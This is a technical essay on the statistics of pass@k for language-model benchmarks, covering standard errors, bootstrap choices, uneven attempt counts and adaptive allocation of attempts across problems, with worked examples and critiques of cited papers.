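These margins are small because they apply to averages over many problems, and they cover only the score on those exact problems. The advice is reasonable for a benchmark with several hundred problems, but not for single problems, where n = 4k still allows a margin of ±0.43, or for very small benchmarks. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Fang and colleagues report a pass@k of 0.344 for their method and 0.291 for the model's default method. The 5.3-point gap is smaller than the worst-case margin on either score.

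Fang and colleagues reply that the real error must be smaller than the worst case, partly because the success rate on hard problems such as AIME's is often exactly 0. The real error is very likely smaller, since problems differ in difficulty, but it is harder to establish that success rates are often exactly 0. With n = 128 and k = 32, the error is largest at a success rate of about 0.017, and a problem with that rate produces no successes in 128 samples about 12% of the time. Some of the problems that appear to have a success rate of 0 could therefore be among the worst measured.

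Hariri, Samandar and colleagues go further in *Don't Pass@k*, arguing that pass@k often ranks models misleadingly when attempts are few. They propose ranking models by Bayesian estimates of their underlying success probability instead. This avoids magnifying error at large k, but it doesn't show what many attempts would achieve, since a model with a lower average success rate can still have the higher pass@k.

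### At k = n and beyond

Li and colleagues tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts per task, and reported pass@20. Each task's estimate is therefore 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.35%, succeeding at least once on 453 tasks and never on the other 54. This average is fairly precise, because having only 20 attempts per task adds a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. The individual estimates are much less reliable for identifying which tasks the model can solve, because a model with a success rate of 0.05 on a task has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts.

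The estimate at k = n also discards most of the data, since 1 success in 50 attempts and 25 successes in 50 both give a pass@50 of 1. Kazdan and colleagues prove a lemma relating the estimates at different k, and conclude from it that the estimate at any one k determines all the others. This is true only if that estimate is below 1, because an estimate of 1 doesn't determine c, the number of successes.

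Standard errors are also unreliable here. Milletarì and Kundu substitute c/n for p in the exact variance formula, so the estimated variance is zero when c is 0 or n, as it is with the Wald formula.

A better method for a single problem is to compute the Clopper–Pearson interval for p and transform both limits with 1 − (1 − p)^k. Because pass@k always rises with p, the new interval contains the true pass@k exactly when the original contains the true p, so both have the same coverage. After 1 success in 50 attempts, the 95% interval is 0.005 to 0.68 for pass@10 and 0.025 to 0.996 for pass@50. The unbiased estimate of pass@50 is 1, which lies outside the interval. This can happen because an unbiased estimator is only guaranteed to be right on average over many repetitions.

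For k above n, no unbiased estimator exists at all. Any estimate based on n attempts has an expected value of the form

Σ f(c)·C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c),

where f(c) is the estimate after c successes. This is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas 1 − (1 − p)^k is a polynomial of degree k. Two polynomials of different degree can't agree for every p between 0 and 1. Using the order of the successes doesn't help, because the probability of any particular sequence of n results is also a polynomial of degree n. The argument assumes that the evaluator fixed n in advance, and attempts that stop at the first success need separate treatment.

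The plug-in formula still produces a number for any k, but that number can be far too low when k is much larger than the number of attempts, n. When no attempt succeeds, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n, the formula gives 0 for every k. Its average therefore can't exceed 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the true pass@n. For the hard problem with 50 attempts, the average plug-in estimate stays below 0.395 however large k becomes, although the true pass@500 is 0.993.

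Zero successes leave the widest range of possibilities. Putting the exact limit behind the rule of three, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), into the formula for k attempts gives a 95% upper limit on pass@k of

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

The limit depends only on the ratio of k to n. It is 0.45 at k = n/5, 0.95 at k = n, and within about one part in ten trillion of 1 at k = 10n. A model that has failed at a problem 10,000 times in a row could therefore have no chance of solving it, or it could have a 95% chance of solving it within another 10,000 attempts and be practically certain to solve it within another 100,000.

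Narrowing that range requires information beyond the problem's own attempts. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues get this information from the benchmark's other problems by estimating how success rates are distributed across them.

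## What error bar belongs on a benchmark average?

A benchmark's pass@k is the mean of its P per-problem estimates. Let q_i = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k be the true pass@k of problem i, and let v_i be the variance of its unbiased estimate from n attempts, as calculated in the previous section.

If the target is the score on these exact problems, only the within-problem error counts. Attempts at different problems are independent, so their variances add, and taking the mean divides the total by P²:

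Var(these problems) = (1/P²) Σ v_i.

If the target is the score on a larger population of problems, the between-problem error counts as well. The law of total variance splits the variance of the score into two parts, namely the average of its variance for a given set of problems and the variance of its mean from one set to another. Let v̄ be the population average of v_i, and τ² the variance of the true q_i across the population. With independently drawn problems, the result is

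Var(population) = v̄/P + τ²/P.

The first part is the within-problem variance, and the second is the between-problem variance. Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula for pass@1 and note that the same split applies to pass@k. Testing more problems shrinks both parts.

### The running example

At k = 1, v_i is 0.25/50 = 0.005 for an easy problem and 0.0099/50 = 0.0002 for a hard one, which gives an average of 0.0026. Dividing by 100 problems and taking the square root gives a within-problem standard error of 0.0051. The true rates, 0.5 and 0.01, both lie 0.245 from their mean, so τ is 0.245 and the between-problem standard error is 0.0245. The same calculation at larger k gives:

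| k | Within-problem SE | Between-problem SE | Population SE | SE if within part is added twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0245 | 0.0250 | 0.0255 |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.0452 | 0.0461 | 0.0470 |
| 25 | 0.0201 | 0.0389 | 0.0438 | 0.0482 |
| 50 | 0.0346 | 0.0303 | 0.0459 | 0.0575 |

At k = 1, nearly all the error comes from the choice of problems (the between-problem part). The within-problem part grows with k because the estimates for hard problems get noisier, and it overtakes the between-problem part at about k = 45. The between-problem part rises at first, because at k = 10 the model solves almost every easy problem but few of the hard ones, and then falls as the model solves more of the hard ones at larger k.

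The score at k = 50 therefore has a 95% margin of about ±0.07 for these 100 problems and ±0.09 for the population. At k = 1, the margins are ±0.01 and ±0.05, so an evaluator who reports one without saying which it is could mislead readers about the uncertainty by a factor of five.

Treating all 5,000 attempts as independent draws gives a standard error of √(0.255 × 0.745/5,000) = 0.0062 at k = 1. This is slightly too large for the average on these problems, and too small by a factor of four for the average over the population of problems. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, pooling the attempts this way gives a standard error of 0.025, while the correct one for a population of tasks is 0.073. The pooled standard error keeps shrinking with more attempts, even though there are still only 20 tasks.

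### The spread across problems already contains both parts

The true τ² is unknown, but an evaluator rarely needs it. Each estimate equals the true q_i plus an error from having made only n attempts, so the estimates vary across problems for both reasons. If s² is their sample variance, its expected value is τ² + v̄. The population standard error is then simply

SE = s/√P.

Adding the within-problem part to this would count it twice. In the running example, doing so widens the error bar by 2% at k = 1 and by 25% at k = 50.

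Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, use s/√P for the error bars on their pass@k curves. They describe these bars as reflecting variation across problems, not across repeated generations for a single problem. The formula is right for a population of problems, but the description is wrong because the estimates used to compute s already contain noise from repeated generations. With 151 generations per problem, this noise is small at low k and can be large as k approaches 151. A reader who took the description literally might add the noise a second time.

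The same mistake is easy to make with the two-part formula. Li and colleagues give the formula for pass@1 and substitute observed success rates for the true ones. An evaluator who does this in both parts counts the within-problem noise twice, because the variance of the observed rates already includes it. Li and colleagues avoid this in their pass@1 intervals by resampling tasks and adding no separate within-task variance. Their pass@20 intervals, however, look slightly too wide. Qwen3.8-27B solved 453 of the 507 tasks at least once, and resampling those outcomes would give a margin of about ±2.7 percentage points, but the reported margin is ±2.9. Double counting would widen the margin, although the paper mentions no such step.

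At k = n, every per-problem estimate is 0 or 1, so the population score is an ordinary proportion and the intervals for a single success rate apply to it. The choice of interval matters when the score is very low or very high. MiniMax-M2.5 solved 3 of the 507 tasks in 20 attempts each, and Li and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0 to 1.31% for its pass@20. The Wilson interval is 0.2% to 1.7%, which correctly excludes zero because the model solved three tasks.

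An error bar for these exact problems requires an estimate of each v_i. When k is at most n/2, an unbiased one is

[C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)]² − C(n − c, 2k)/C(n, 2k).

The first term averages v_i + (1 − p_i)^(2k), and the second removes the extra (1 − p_i)^(2k). At k = 1 the expression reduces to (c/n)(1 − c/n)/(n − 1). For k above n/2, no unbiased estimate of v_i exists, since it would require estimating a polynomial of degree 2k from only n attempts. With 50 attempts per problem, the fixed-benchmark error bar is harder to estimate from k = 26 upwards, although the score itself has an unbiased estimate up to k = 50. The usual alternative substitutes c/n for p_i in the exact variance formula, which gives a standard error of about 0.020 at k = 50 when the true one is 0.035. Using s/√P is safer because it gives 0.046, which overestimates the fixed-benchmark standard error.

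### What to resample in a bootstrap

A bootstrap can resample the attempts, the problems or both. The table gives each method's typical standard error in the running example, with the correct value for that method's target in brackets.

| What the evaluator resamples | Target | SE at k = 1 | SE at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts within each problem | These exact problems | 0.005 (0.005) | 0.020 (0.035) |
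| Problems, each with all its attempts | The population | 0.025 (0.025) | 0.046 (0.046) |
| Problems, then attempts within each | None exactly | 0.025 (0.025) | 0.048 (0.046) |

Resampling attempts keeps the 100 problems fixed, so it leaves out the between-problem error. It works well at small k but fails when k is close to n. A problem with no successes in 50 attempts has none in any resample, so its estimated error is zero. Resampling also draws attempts with replacement, which reproduces the bias of the plug-in estimate. At k = 50 the resampled scores average 0.637, below the true score of 0.697. A 95% interval taken from their percentiles would contain the true score only about a fifth of the time.

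Resampling problems avoids this difficulty if the evaluator computes each problem's estimate once, from all its attempts, and then resamples the estimates. Those estimates already include the noise from the attempts, so this method counts it only once. For a plain average, it gives practically the same answer as s/√P. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* therefore calls bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or estimator is complicated. Neither method is reliable with very few problems.

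Resampling both problems and attempts counts the within-problem noise twice, once in the observed estimates and again in the resampled attempts. The excess is negligible at k = 1. At k = 50, it would be much larger than the table suggests, but resampling attempts reproduces only part of the noise, which partly cancels the double counting. The resampled scores are still centered on the wrong value. There is no reason to use this method for an average with equal attempts per problem.

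### Is a benchmark a sample of anything?

The population formula assumes that the problems are independent random draws, as does *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. But Milletarì and Kundu warn that this is a modeling assumption that may not match how a benchmark was built, and that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model.

Few benchmarks meet the assumption that their tasks were sampled from a larger population. Li and colleagues wrote workflow templates for five business domains, turned them into tasks, and then removed those that were ambiguous, broken or impossible to verify. They did not sample the remaining 507 tasks from a larger list. At best, the population is the set of tasks that the same people might have produced by the same procedure. An error bar for this population is still useful, because it estimates how much the score depends on which tasks happened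 to be written. It can't account for a category of work that they overlooked or filtered out.

Sometimes the tested problems really are a sample from a larger set, as with the 128 GSM8K problems in Large Language Monkeys. If the target is the score on a finite pool of M problems and P of them are tested, the between-problem variance is multiplied by 1 − P/M. Testing 100 problems from a pool of 200 halves it, and testing the whole pool removes it, leaving only the within-problem error.

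Related problems violate the independence assumption, but an evaluator can correct for this. MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics, contains the same 250 questions in ten languages, and DROP has many questions about each passage of text. A model that struggles with a passage will probably miss several questions about it, so those questions contain less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Clustered standard errors account for this by adding the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of questions in the same group. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, this correction raised the standard error for Anthropic models by a factor of 1.9 on MGSM and 3.05 on DROP. The same correction applies to per-problem estimates of pass@k, and the equivalent bootstrap resamples whole groups.

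For most uses, the population error bar seems the better default, with the fixed-benchmark error bar beside it whenever the two differ much. Anyone who rejects the idea of a population can still report the fixed-benchmark error bar, which applies only to these exact problems.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

When two models attempt the same problems, their scores share some of the between-problem error. A draw with unusually many hard problems lowers both scores. The evaluator can remove the shared part by subtracting one model's estimate from the other's on each problem and computing the standard error of these differences:

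SE(difference) = s_d/√P,

where s_d is their standard deviation across problems. The corresponding variance is

(τ_A² + τ_B² − 2·Cov(q_A, q_B) + v̄_A + v̄_B)/P.

The covariance is positive if the same problems tend to be hard for both models. The last two terms are not reduced, because one model's attempts are independent of the other's.

Suppose a second model has a success rate of 0.55 on the easy problems of the running example and 0.02 on the hard ones. Its pass@1 is 0.03 higher than the first model's. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the standard error of this difference is 0.037, so the improvement looks like noise. The paired standard error is 0.0075, so the difference is four standard errors.

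At k = 50 the second model leads by 0.12, but pairing reduces the standard error only from 0.060 to 0.050. Most of the remaining error comes from the attempts, which pairing can't remove. An evaluator comparing models at large k needs more attempts as well as shared problems.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* calls the reduction "free" and recommends reporting paired differences with their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. The correlation lets readers work out the paired error for themselves:

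SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·SE_A·SE_B·Corr).

When two averages have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is half what the unpaired formula gives. Jain and colleagues plot ordinary pass@k beside the result of retokenization, which splits the same prompt into different tokens. Both curves use the same problems, so checking whether their error bands overlap is a poor test of whether the curves differ.

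The formula can also show when pairing would not change a conclusion. Li and colleagues report pass@1 scores of 66.50% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.36% for GPT-5.4, with standard errors of 1.91 and 1.63 points, and conclude that the two are compatible. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. Pairing with a correlation of 0.8 would only reduce it to about 1.15 points, which is about the same as the 1.14-point gap, so the scores would still be compatible.

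Milletarì and Kundu compare the base version of Qwen3.8-27B with a fine-tuned one on the same tasks. In the hotel and travel booking scenario, the mean pass rate rose from 0.534 to 0.627. The standard errors of the two scores are 0.033 and 0.035, which would give 0.048 for an unpaired difference, but they report an error of only 0.011 on the gap. This error appears to apply only to these exact tasks and to exclude between-task variation, because the published means and standard errors imply that within-task noise alone contributes about 0.011 with 20 attempts per task. The other four scenarios follow the same pattern.

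The error bars on the scores and on the gap in that comparison therefore seem to measure uncertainty about different quantities. The gap's error bar of 0.011 would be right for booking tasks in general only if fine-tuning had raised the true success rate by the same amount on every task. The observed rate rose on 62 tasks and fell on 24, though some of those changes are noise. The improvement is probably real, since it is nearly two standard errors even without pairing.

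The confidence intervals for the overall difference at k = 5 and k = 20 both include zero. Milletarì and Kundu interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, without substantially expanding the set of solvable tasks. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from a lack of significance. With 507 tasks and a pass@20 near 89%, the unpaired margin on a difference is almost four points, so a gain of two or three points could easily go undetected.

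### More problems or more attempts?

Suppose an evaluator can afford B attempts in total and spreads them equally, so that n = B/P. For pass@1, the population variance becomes

τ²/P + E[p(1 − p)]/B.

The second term doesn't depend on how the evaluator divides the budget. The first shrinks as P grows, so the best plan for estimating pass@1 is to attempt as many problems as possible once each. For pass@k, each problem needs at least k attempts, which limits how far this can go. With 5,000 attempts and problems drawn from the same half-easy, half-hard population, the standard errors are:

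| Problems × attempts | Pass@1 | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 × 1 | 0.006 | no unbiased estimate |
| 500 × 10 | 0.012 | no unbiased estimate |
| 100 × 50 | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| 50 × 100 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| 25 × 200 | 0.049 | 0.068 |

The smallest allowed number of attempts per problem is the best choice for pass@50 here, even though it gives very poor estimates for single problems. It would not be the best choice if every problem had a success rate of 0.01. The standard error would then be 0.049 with 100 problems and 50 attempts at each, but 0.046 with 50 problems and 100 attempts at each. When all problems are equally difficult, adding more of them provides no new information, and 100 attempts at one problem contain many more subsets of 50 than two separate sets of 50 do.

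For large k, doubling the attempts per problem from k to 2k and halving the number of problems lowers the variance of the benchmark average only if the variance of the true pass@k across problems is below the average of x²(1 − x)², where x = (1 − p)^(k/2). That average can't exceed 1/16, so this can't help if the standard deviation of the true pass@k is 0.25 or more. In the running example the standard deviation is 0.30, so it wouldn't help.

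New problems usually cost more than new attempts, because someone has to write and check them. If obtaining one problem costs as much as a attempts, the best number of attempts per problem for pass@1 is

n = √(a·E[p(1 − p)]/τ²).

In the running example, with a = 100, this comes to about 15.

The number of problems is often fixed, so only the number of attempts per problem can be chosen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates how much extra attempts reduce the variance of pass@1 when success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one attempt per problem, two reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Extra attempts can help more at high k. With the 100 problems of the running example, going from 50 to 200 attempts per problem leaves the population standard error of pass@1 at about 0.025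 but cuts that of pass@50 from 0.046 to 0.034.

The same tradeoff applies when comparing two models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates the smallest difference in mean score that an evaluation with 198 questions would detect 80% of the time. Making ten attempts per question instead of one reduces this difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Using the same 1,980 attempts per model on 1,980 different questions would reduce it to about 4.2 points.

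Some evaluations can remove the within-problem error without repeated attempts. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the model's probability for the correct token is p_i itself, and pass@k can be calculated exactly from it. Lowering the sampling temperature is not a substitute, because it changes p_i. At temperature zero every attempt should produce the same answer, so each p_i becomes 0 or 1. In a true-or-false example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, this triples the between-problem variance from 1/12 to 1/4. It also makes pass@k equal to pass@1.

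## What happens when problems get different numbers of attempts?

The standard errors above apply when every problem has the same number of attempts. In real data, the number of attempts n_i often varies by problem because some runs crash, a rate limit cuts a batch short, or someone merges several evaluations. If an attempt's outcome doesn't affect whether it goes missing, each observed rate c_i/n_i is still right on average, but noisier. If a time limit mostly removes long, failing attempts, the observed rates will be too high, and no method of averaging them can correct for that.

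### Averaging rates or pooling attempts

Suppose a model succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts at one problem and 10 of 1,000 at another. The mean of the two rates is (0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.255. Pooling the attempts gives 15/1,010 ≈ 0.015.

The mean estimates the chance of success on a problem chosen at random from the two, while the pooled rate estimates the chance of success for an attempt chosen at random from the log, where 99% of the attempts were at the second problem. A company might want the pooled rate if its attempt counts reflect what users ask for. On a benchmark, the counts usually reflect only logistics, so the mean is the better choice. Jain and colleagues take this approach, calculating pass@k for each task from its own n_i and c_i and then averaging over tasks.

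If the evaluator in the running example makes 10 attempts at each easy problem and 90 at each hard one, the total is still 5,000. The mean of the per-problem success rates still averages 0.255, but the pooled rate falls to about 0.059 even though the model hasn't changed.

Giving every problem's success rate equal weight keeps the target the same, even when one rate comes from 10 attempts and another from 1,000. Weighting each rate by its precision, which is one divided by its variance, changes the target. Precision weighting is the usual way to combine several measurements of the same quantity, but the success rates of different problems are different quantities. The weight of problem i is n_i/(p_i(1 − p_i)), which for a given number of attempts is largest when the rate is near 0 or 1. In the running example, even with 50 attempts at every problem, each hard problem gets 25 times the weight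 of an easy one, and the weighted average is 0.029 instead of 0.255.

In practice the evaluator also has to estimate the variances, which makes matters worse. A problem with 1 success in 50 attempts gets about 13 times the weight of a problem with 25 successes in 50, and a problem with no successes has an estimated variance of zero and therefore infinite weight. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) addresses the same instability when combining scores from several judges. Its algorithm adds a constant to each estimated standard deviation, which keeps the weights finite. In a benchmark average, the weights would still favor problems with observed success rates near 0 or 1.

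Weights that depend only on n_i are safer, provided the counts are unrelated to difficulty. The best such weights for pass@1 are proportional to 1/(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/n_i), where τ² is again the between-problem variance. If half the problems in the running example get 10 attempts and half get 90, regardless of difficulty, these weights give a population standard error only 0.4% lower than a plain average does. The gain is small because most of the error comes from the choice of problems.

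### The standard error of an uneven average

For the score on these exact problems, the variance is still (1/P²) Σ v_i, but each v_i now depends on that problem's own count. For pass@1 this gives

SE = (1/P)·√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i).

Each problem's number of attempts, n_i, enters the variance as 1/n_i, so a few problems with few attempts can contribute most of the error. If the counts are unrelated to difficulty, the variance is on average the same as if every problem had received the harmonic mean of the counts (one divided by the average of 1/n_i). If half the problems get 10 attempts and half get 90, the ordinary mean is 50 but the harmonic mean is 18. Estimating this error from the data requires at least two attempts at every problem, because the unbiased variance estimate divides by n_i − 1.

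For a population of problems, s/√P needs no change, because the spread between estimates already includes the noise from short runs.

### Pass@k beyond the shortest run

The unbiased estimator of pass@k requires at least k attempts at each problem. Without a statistical model, an evaluator can therefore estimate the benchmark's pass@k only for k up to the smallest number of attempts at any problem. The pass@k function in Hugging Face's *code eval*, a tool for scoring generated programs, enforces this limit by leaving out any larger k.

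Dropping the problems with too few attempts makes larger k possible, but it changes the benchmark. Suppose a rate limit leaves 20 of the 50 hard problems in the running example with 30 attempts each, while the other 80 problems in the benchmark have 50. Up to k = 30, the evaluator can use all 100 problems. At k = 31, only 80 remain, and the expected score jumps from 0.630 to 0.725, although the true pass@k rises by less than half a percentage point. At k = 50, these 80 problems have a true score of 0.773, compared with 0.697 for the full benchmark.

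The share of problems with at least one success is not a substitute for pass@k, because it depends on how attempts are divided among problems. It averages 0.80 with 10 attempts at each easy problem and 90 at each hard one, but 0.70 with 50 attempts at every problem, even though the total number of attempts is the same.

The unbiased estimator can use a different n_i for each problem, so truncating every problem to the same number of attempts is often unnecessary for k up to the smallest n_i. In those cases, truncation only discards information. On a hard problem, cutting 50 attempts to 10 raises the standard error of pass@10 from 0.129 to 0.294. Truncation does help with methods that require equal counts, as long as it is done without looking at the outcomes. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the usual regression of log pass@k on log k is one such method, since it uses the benchmark's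 score at every k up to the number of attempts per problem.

Another remedy is to report how many problems each k covers, so readers can see where the benchmark changes. Bounds are more informative. For a problem with fewer than k attempts, pass@k must lie between its pass@n_i, which has an unbiased estimate, and 1. In the rate-limit example, this puts the benchmark's pass@50 between about 0.671 and 0.818, before allowing for sampling error. The range is wide, but it applies to the original 100 problems and requires no assumptions about how difficulty varies.

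The remaining option is to model statistically how success rates vary across problems, using for example the hierarchical priors of Verine and colleagues or the beta-binomial model, whose likelihood allows a different n_i for each problem. A model can estimate pass@k at any k, but when k exceeds the smallest n_i, the estimate depends partly on the model's assumptions.

### A test with uneven counts

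In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how uneven counts affect predictions from such a model. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, for 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge. They drew small samples from these data, used them to predict ASR@N, and compared the predictions with the full data. In the even condition, every request had n attempts. In the uneven condition, they chose each request's number of attempts uniformly at random from 1 to 2n, which keeps the average almost the same. They repeated the experiment five times.

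The uneven samples gave systematically larger errors. Feng and colleagues attribute this to noise that varies between requests, which reduces the effective information available to fit the model. The harmonic mean of the attempt counts gives a rough idea of the loss. Counts spread evenly from 1 to 100 average 50.5, but their harmonic mean is about 19. The harmonic mean is exact only for the within-problem variance of pass@1, but a request with two or three attempts also adds little information to a fitted model.

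Uneven counts also changed which of their estimators did best. Both of the main ones begin by fitting a beta distribution to the success rates. SABER-Plugin calculates ASR@N from the fitted distribution alone (despite its name, it is not the plug-in estimate discussed earlier). SABER-Anchored starts from the ASR observed at a small number of attempts n and uses only the fitted parameter α to project it forward:

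ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

The anchored version was usually more accurate when every problem got the same number of attempts. When the number varied across problems and averaged about 50, the other version's mean absolute error in predicting ASR@200 was 0.8 percentage points lower. At large N, the anchored version was again more accurate, by 0.2 points.

This is probably because a good anchor is hard to find when requests have different numbers of attempts. If some requests have only one attempt, ASR@1 is the only value that can be estimated without bias for every request. Feng and colleagues note that ASR@1 is always available as an anchor, but the projection formula is a large-n approximation and is least accurate when it starts from 1.

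On GPT-4.1-mini, SABER-Plugin's predictions of ASR@200 from uneven samples were off by 0.3 to 5.8 points, and five of the six were too low. Ordinary plug-in estimates were off by 8.5 to 20.1 points. A statistical model therefore helps considerably, at least when the counts are random. Feng and colleagues suggest that uneven budgets can arise from logging limits, user traffic or adaptive allocation. Their experiment best represents logging limits, because it assigned counts without regard to outcomes or difficulty. Adaptive allocation depends on outcomes, and user traffic may depend on difficulty.

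They also simulated dividing a fixed budget of 10,000 attempts equally among requests. The estimate of α was most stable with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Estimating pass@k with a model doesn't require n to be at least k, so an evaluator with many problems can make far fewer attempts at each.

### The best allocation when the rates are known

An evaluator can also make the counts unequal on purpose, to spend attempts where they reduce the error most. Write the variance of problem i's estimate as v_i/n_i, where v_i now means the variance for a single attempt. The aim is to minimize Σ v_i/n_i with a fixed total Σ n_i = B. One more attempt at problem i reduces the sum by about v_i/n_i². At the best allocation this reduction must be the same for every problem, since otherwise moving an attempt from one problem to another would help. It follows that

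n_i ∝ √v_i.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. Its variance relative to equal allocation is (Σ√v_i)²/(P·Σv_i), which is never above 1.

For pass@1, v_i is p_i(1 − p_i), so problems with success rates near 0.5 get the most attempts. In the running example, each easy problem gets 83 attempts and each hard one gets 17, which lowers the standard error for these exact problems from 0.0051 to 0.0042. The population standard error stays at about 0.025.

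For pass@k at large k, the preference changes. Squaring the first-order standard error from earlier gives a variance of k²·p_i(1 − p_i)^(2k−1)/n_i. The factor k² is the same for every problem, so the best allocation is

n_i ∝ √(p_i(1 − p_i)^(2k−1)).

This is Lemma 1 of Kazdan and colleagues, who derive it for an average of plug-in estimates. The logarithm of p(1 − p)^(2k−1) has slope 1/p − (2k − 1)/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 1/(2k), so that is where the allocation peaks. For k = 100, the peak is at 0.005:

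| Success rate | Attempts relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 23% |
| 0.001 | 67% |
| 0.005 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% |

Easy problems get almost no attempts because the model will solve them within 100 attempts. Problems the model almost never solves also get few attempts, because their pass@100 is close to zero and any estimate of it will be too. Kazdan and colleagues describe the lemma as favoring harder problems at high k, but that holds only for success rates above 1/(2k). Below that rate, harder problems get fewer attempts.

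Dividing attempts unequally can reduce the standard error by a worthwhile amount. With 10,000 attempts in the running example, giving 100 to each problem produces a standard error of 0.023 for pass@50 on these exact problems. Giving 50 to each easy problem and 150 to each hard one lowers it to 0.018, but the evaluator has to know which problems are hard.

The lemma is also weakest where Kazdan and colleagues want to use it, when k is far larger than the number of attempts per problem. At the peak, the first-order formula is accurate only if n is much larger than k/2. They conjecture that adaptive sampling also reduces the variance of their beta-binomial predictions, but leave the analysis to future work.

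*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) divides attempts so that the model solves as many questions as possible. It gives the next attempt to the question with the largest p_i(1 − p_i)^(N_i), where N_i is the number of attempts that question has already had. The share of questions solved this way is not an estimate of pass@k at the average number of attempts.

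### Sampling the problem with the fewest successes

Since the true rates are unknown, Kazdan and colleagues allocate attempts using only the successes and attempts counted so far. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes. Ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts, and any remaining ties are broken at random.

At the start every problem has zero successes, so the rule cycles through them. Once a problem has a success, it gets no more attempts until every other problem also has one. In the running example, each easy problem needs about 2 attempts to succeed once and each hard one about 100, so the first round takes about 5,100 attempts on average. Dividing a similar number of attempts equally among the problems would leave about 30 of the hard ones without a success.

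*Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which uses a similar idea to choose training samples, notes that sampling until the first success takes 1/p_i attempts on average. Over complete rounds, the fewest-successes rule therefore gives each problem a number of attempts roughly proportional to 1/p_i, which differs sharply from Lemma 1 for very hard problems. At k = 100, a problem with a success rate of 0.0001 gets about a third as many attempts as one with a rate of 0.001 under the lemma, but about ten times as many under the rule. If a problem is impossible, the rule eventually spends the entire remaining budget on it, while the lemma gives it no attempts.

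That apparent flaw can be useful, because an evaluator who doesn't know the success rates has to distinguish impossible problems from merely hard ones. In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues gave half of 100 problems a success rate of 0.3 and the other half 0, so the true pass@1,000 was almost exactly 0.5. Under equal allocation, the impossible problems got too few attempts to rule out eventual success, so the predictions were too high and improved slowly as the budget grew. With the adaptive rule, the predictions converged quickly. Lemma 1 can't explain this gain, because under its allocation the impossible problems would get no attempts.

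In another simulation, they drew the success rates of 64 problems uniformly between 0 and 1 and allowed 256 attempts in total. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted pass@1,000 for their beta-binomial fit and for an older method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts observed rates into bins before fitting.

| Fitting method | Equal allocation | Adaptive allocation |
|---|---|---|
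| Beta-binomial | 0.000017 | 0.000006 |
| Binned beta | 0.030 | 0.0026 |

Adaptive allocation reduced the error of the beta-binomial fit by a factor of about three, though the reported intervals overlap. Typical errors were only 0.004 and 0.002, on a true value of about 0.999. Changing the fitting method made far more difference than changing the allocation.

Kazdan and colleagues found that adaptive sampling helped most when success rates were uniform or when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones. It helped little or not at all when most problems were hard, because few problems dropped out early and the rule behaved much like equal allocation. It was never clearly worse than equal allocation on the distributions they tested.

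The evidence from real data is weaker. Kazdan and colleagues say that the benefit of the sampling method alone is hard to isolate with their data sets and sample sizes. Their main comparison pairs adaptive sampling with the beta-binomial fit and equal sampling with the older methods, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes. The simulations suggest that most of the improvement comes from the fit. Adaptive sampling seems worth trying for a benchmark with a few very hard problems, but not something to rely on for a large gain.

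### What adaptive allocation does to simple averages

When earlier outcomes determine the number of attempts, the observed rate c_i/n_i is biased. Suppose a problem has a success rate of 0.5 and the evaluator makes a second attempt only if the first one fails. The observed rate is 1 with probability 0.5, ½ with probability 0.25 and 0 with probability 0.25, so it averages 0.625. If the evaluator instead makes a second attempt only after a success, it averages 0.375. The bias arises because further attempts tend to bring the observed rate closer to the true rate, but only after the early results that trigger them.

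*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that sample means are too low on average under natural conditions, as when a clinical trial tests promising treatments more often. The fewest-successes rule instead makes more attempts on problems where the model has done badly, so the observed rates are too high. If the evaluator in the running example follows the rule until every problem has one success, the mean of the observed rates averages about 0.37, but the true value is 0.255. Pooling the attempts gives a rate that is too low, 0.02, from 100 successes in about 5,100 attempts. Observed per-request rates are also too high in best-of-N jailbreak tests that stop at each request's first success.

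A likelihood-based fit avoids this problem. The rule depends only on past outcomes, so its choices add no parameter-dependent factor to the likelihood, and the beta-binomial fit is the same as if the evaluator had fixed the counts in advance. Kazdan and colleagues use this fact to prove that their predictions converge as the budget grows. The proof fails if even one problem is impossible, because the minimum number of successes then stays at zero and no other problem ever gets past its first success. Even when the predictions converge, the limit can differ from the true pass@k if a beta distribution doesn't fit the benchmark.

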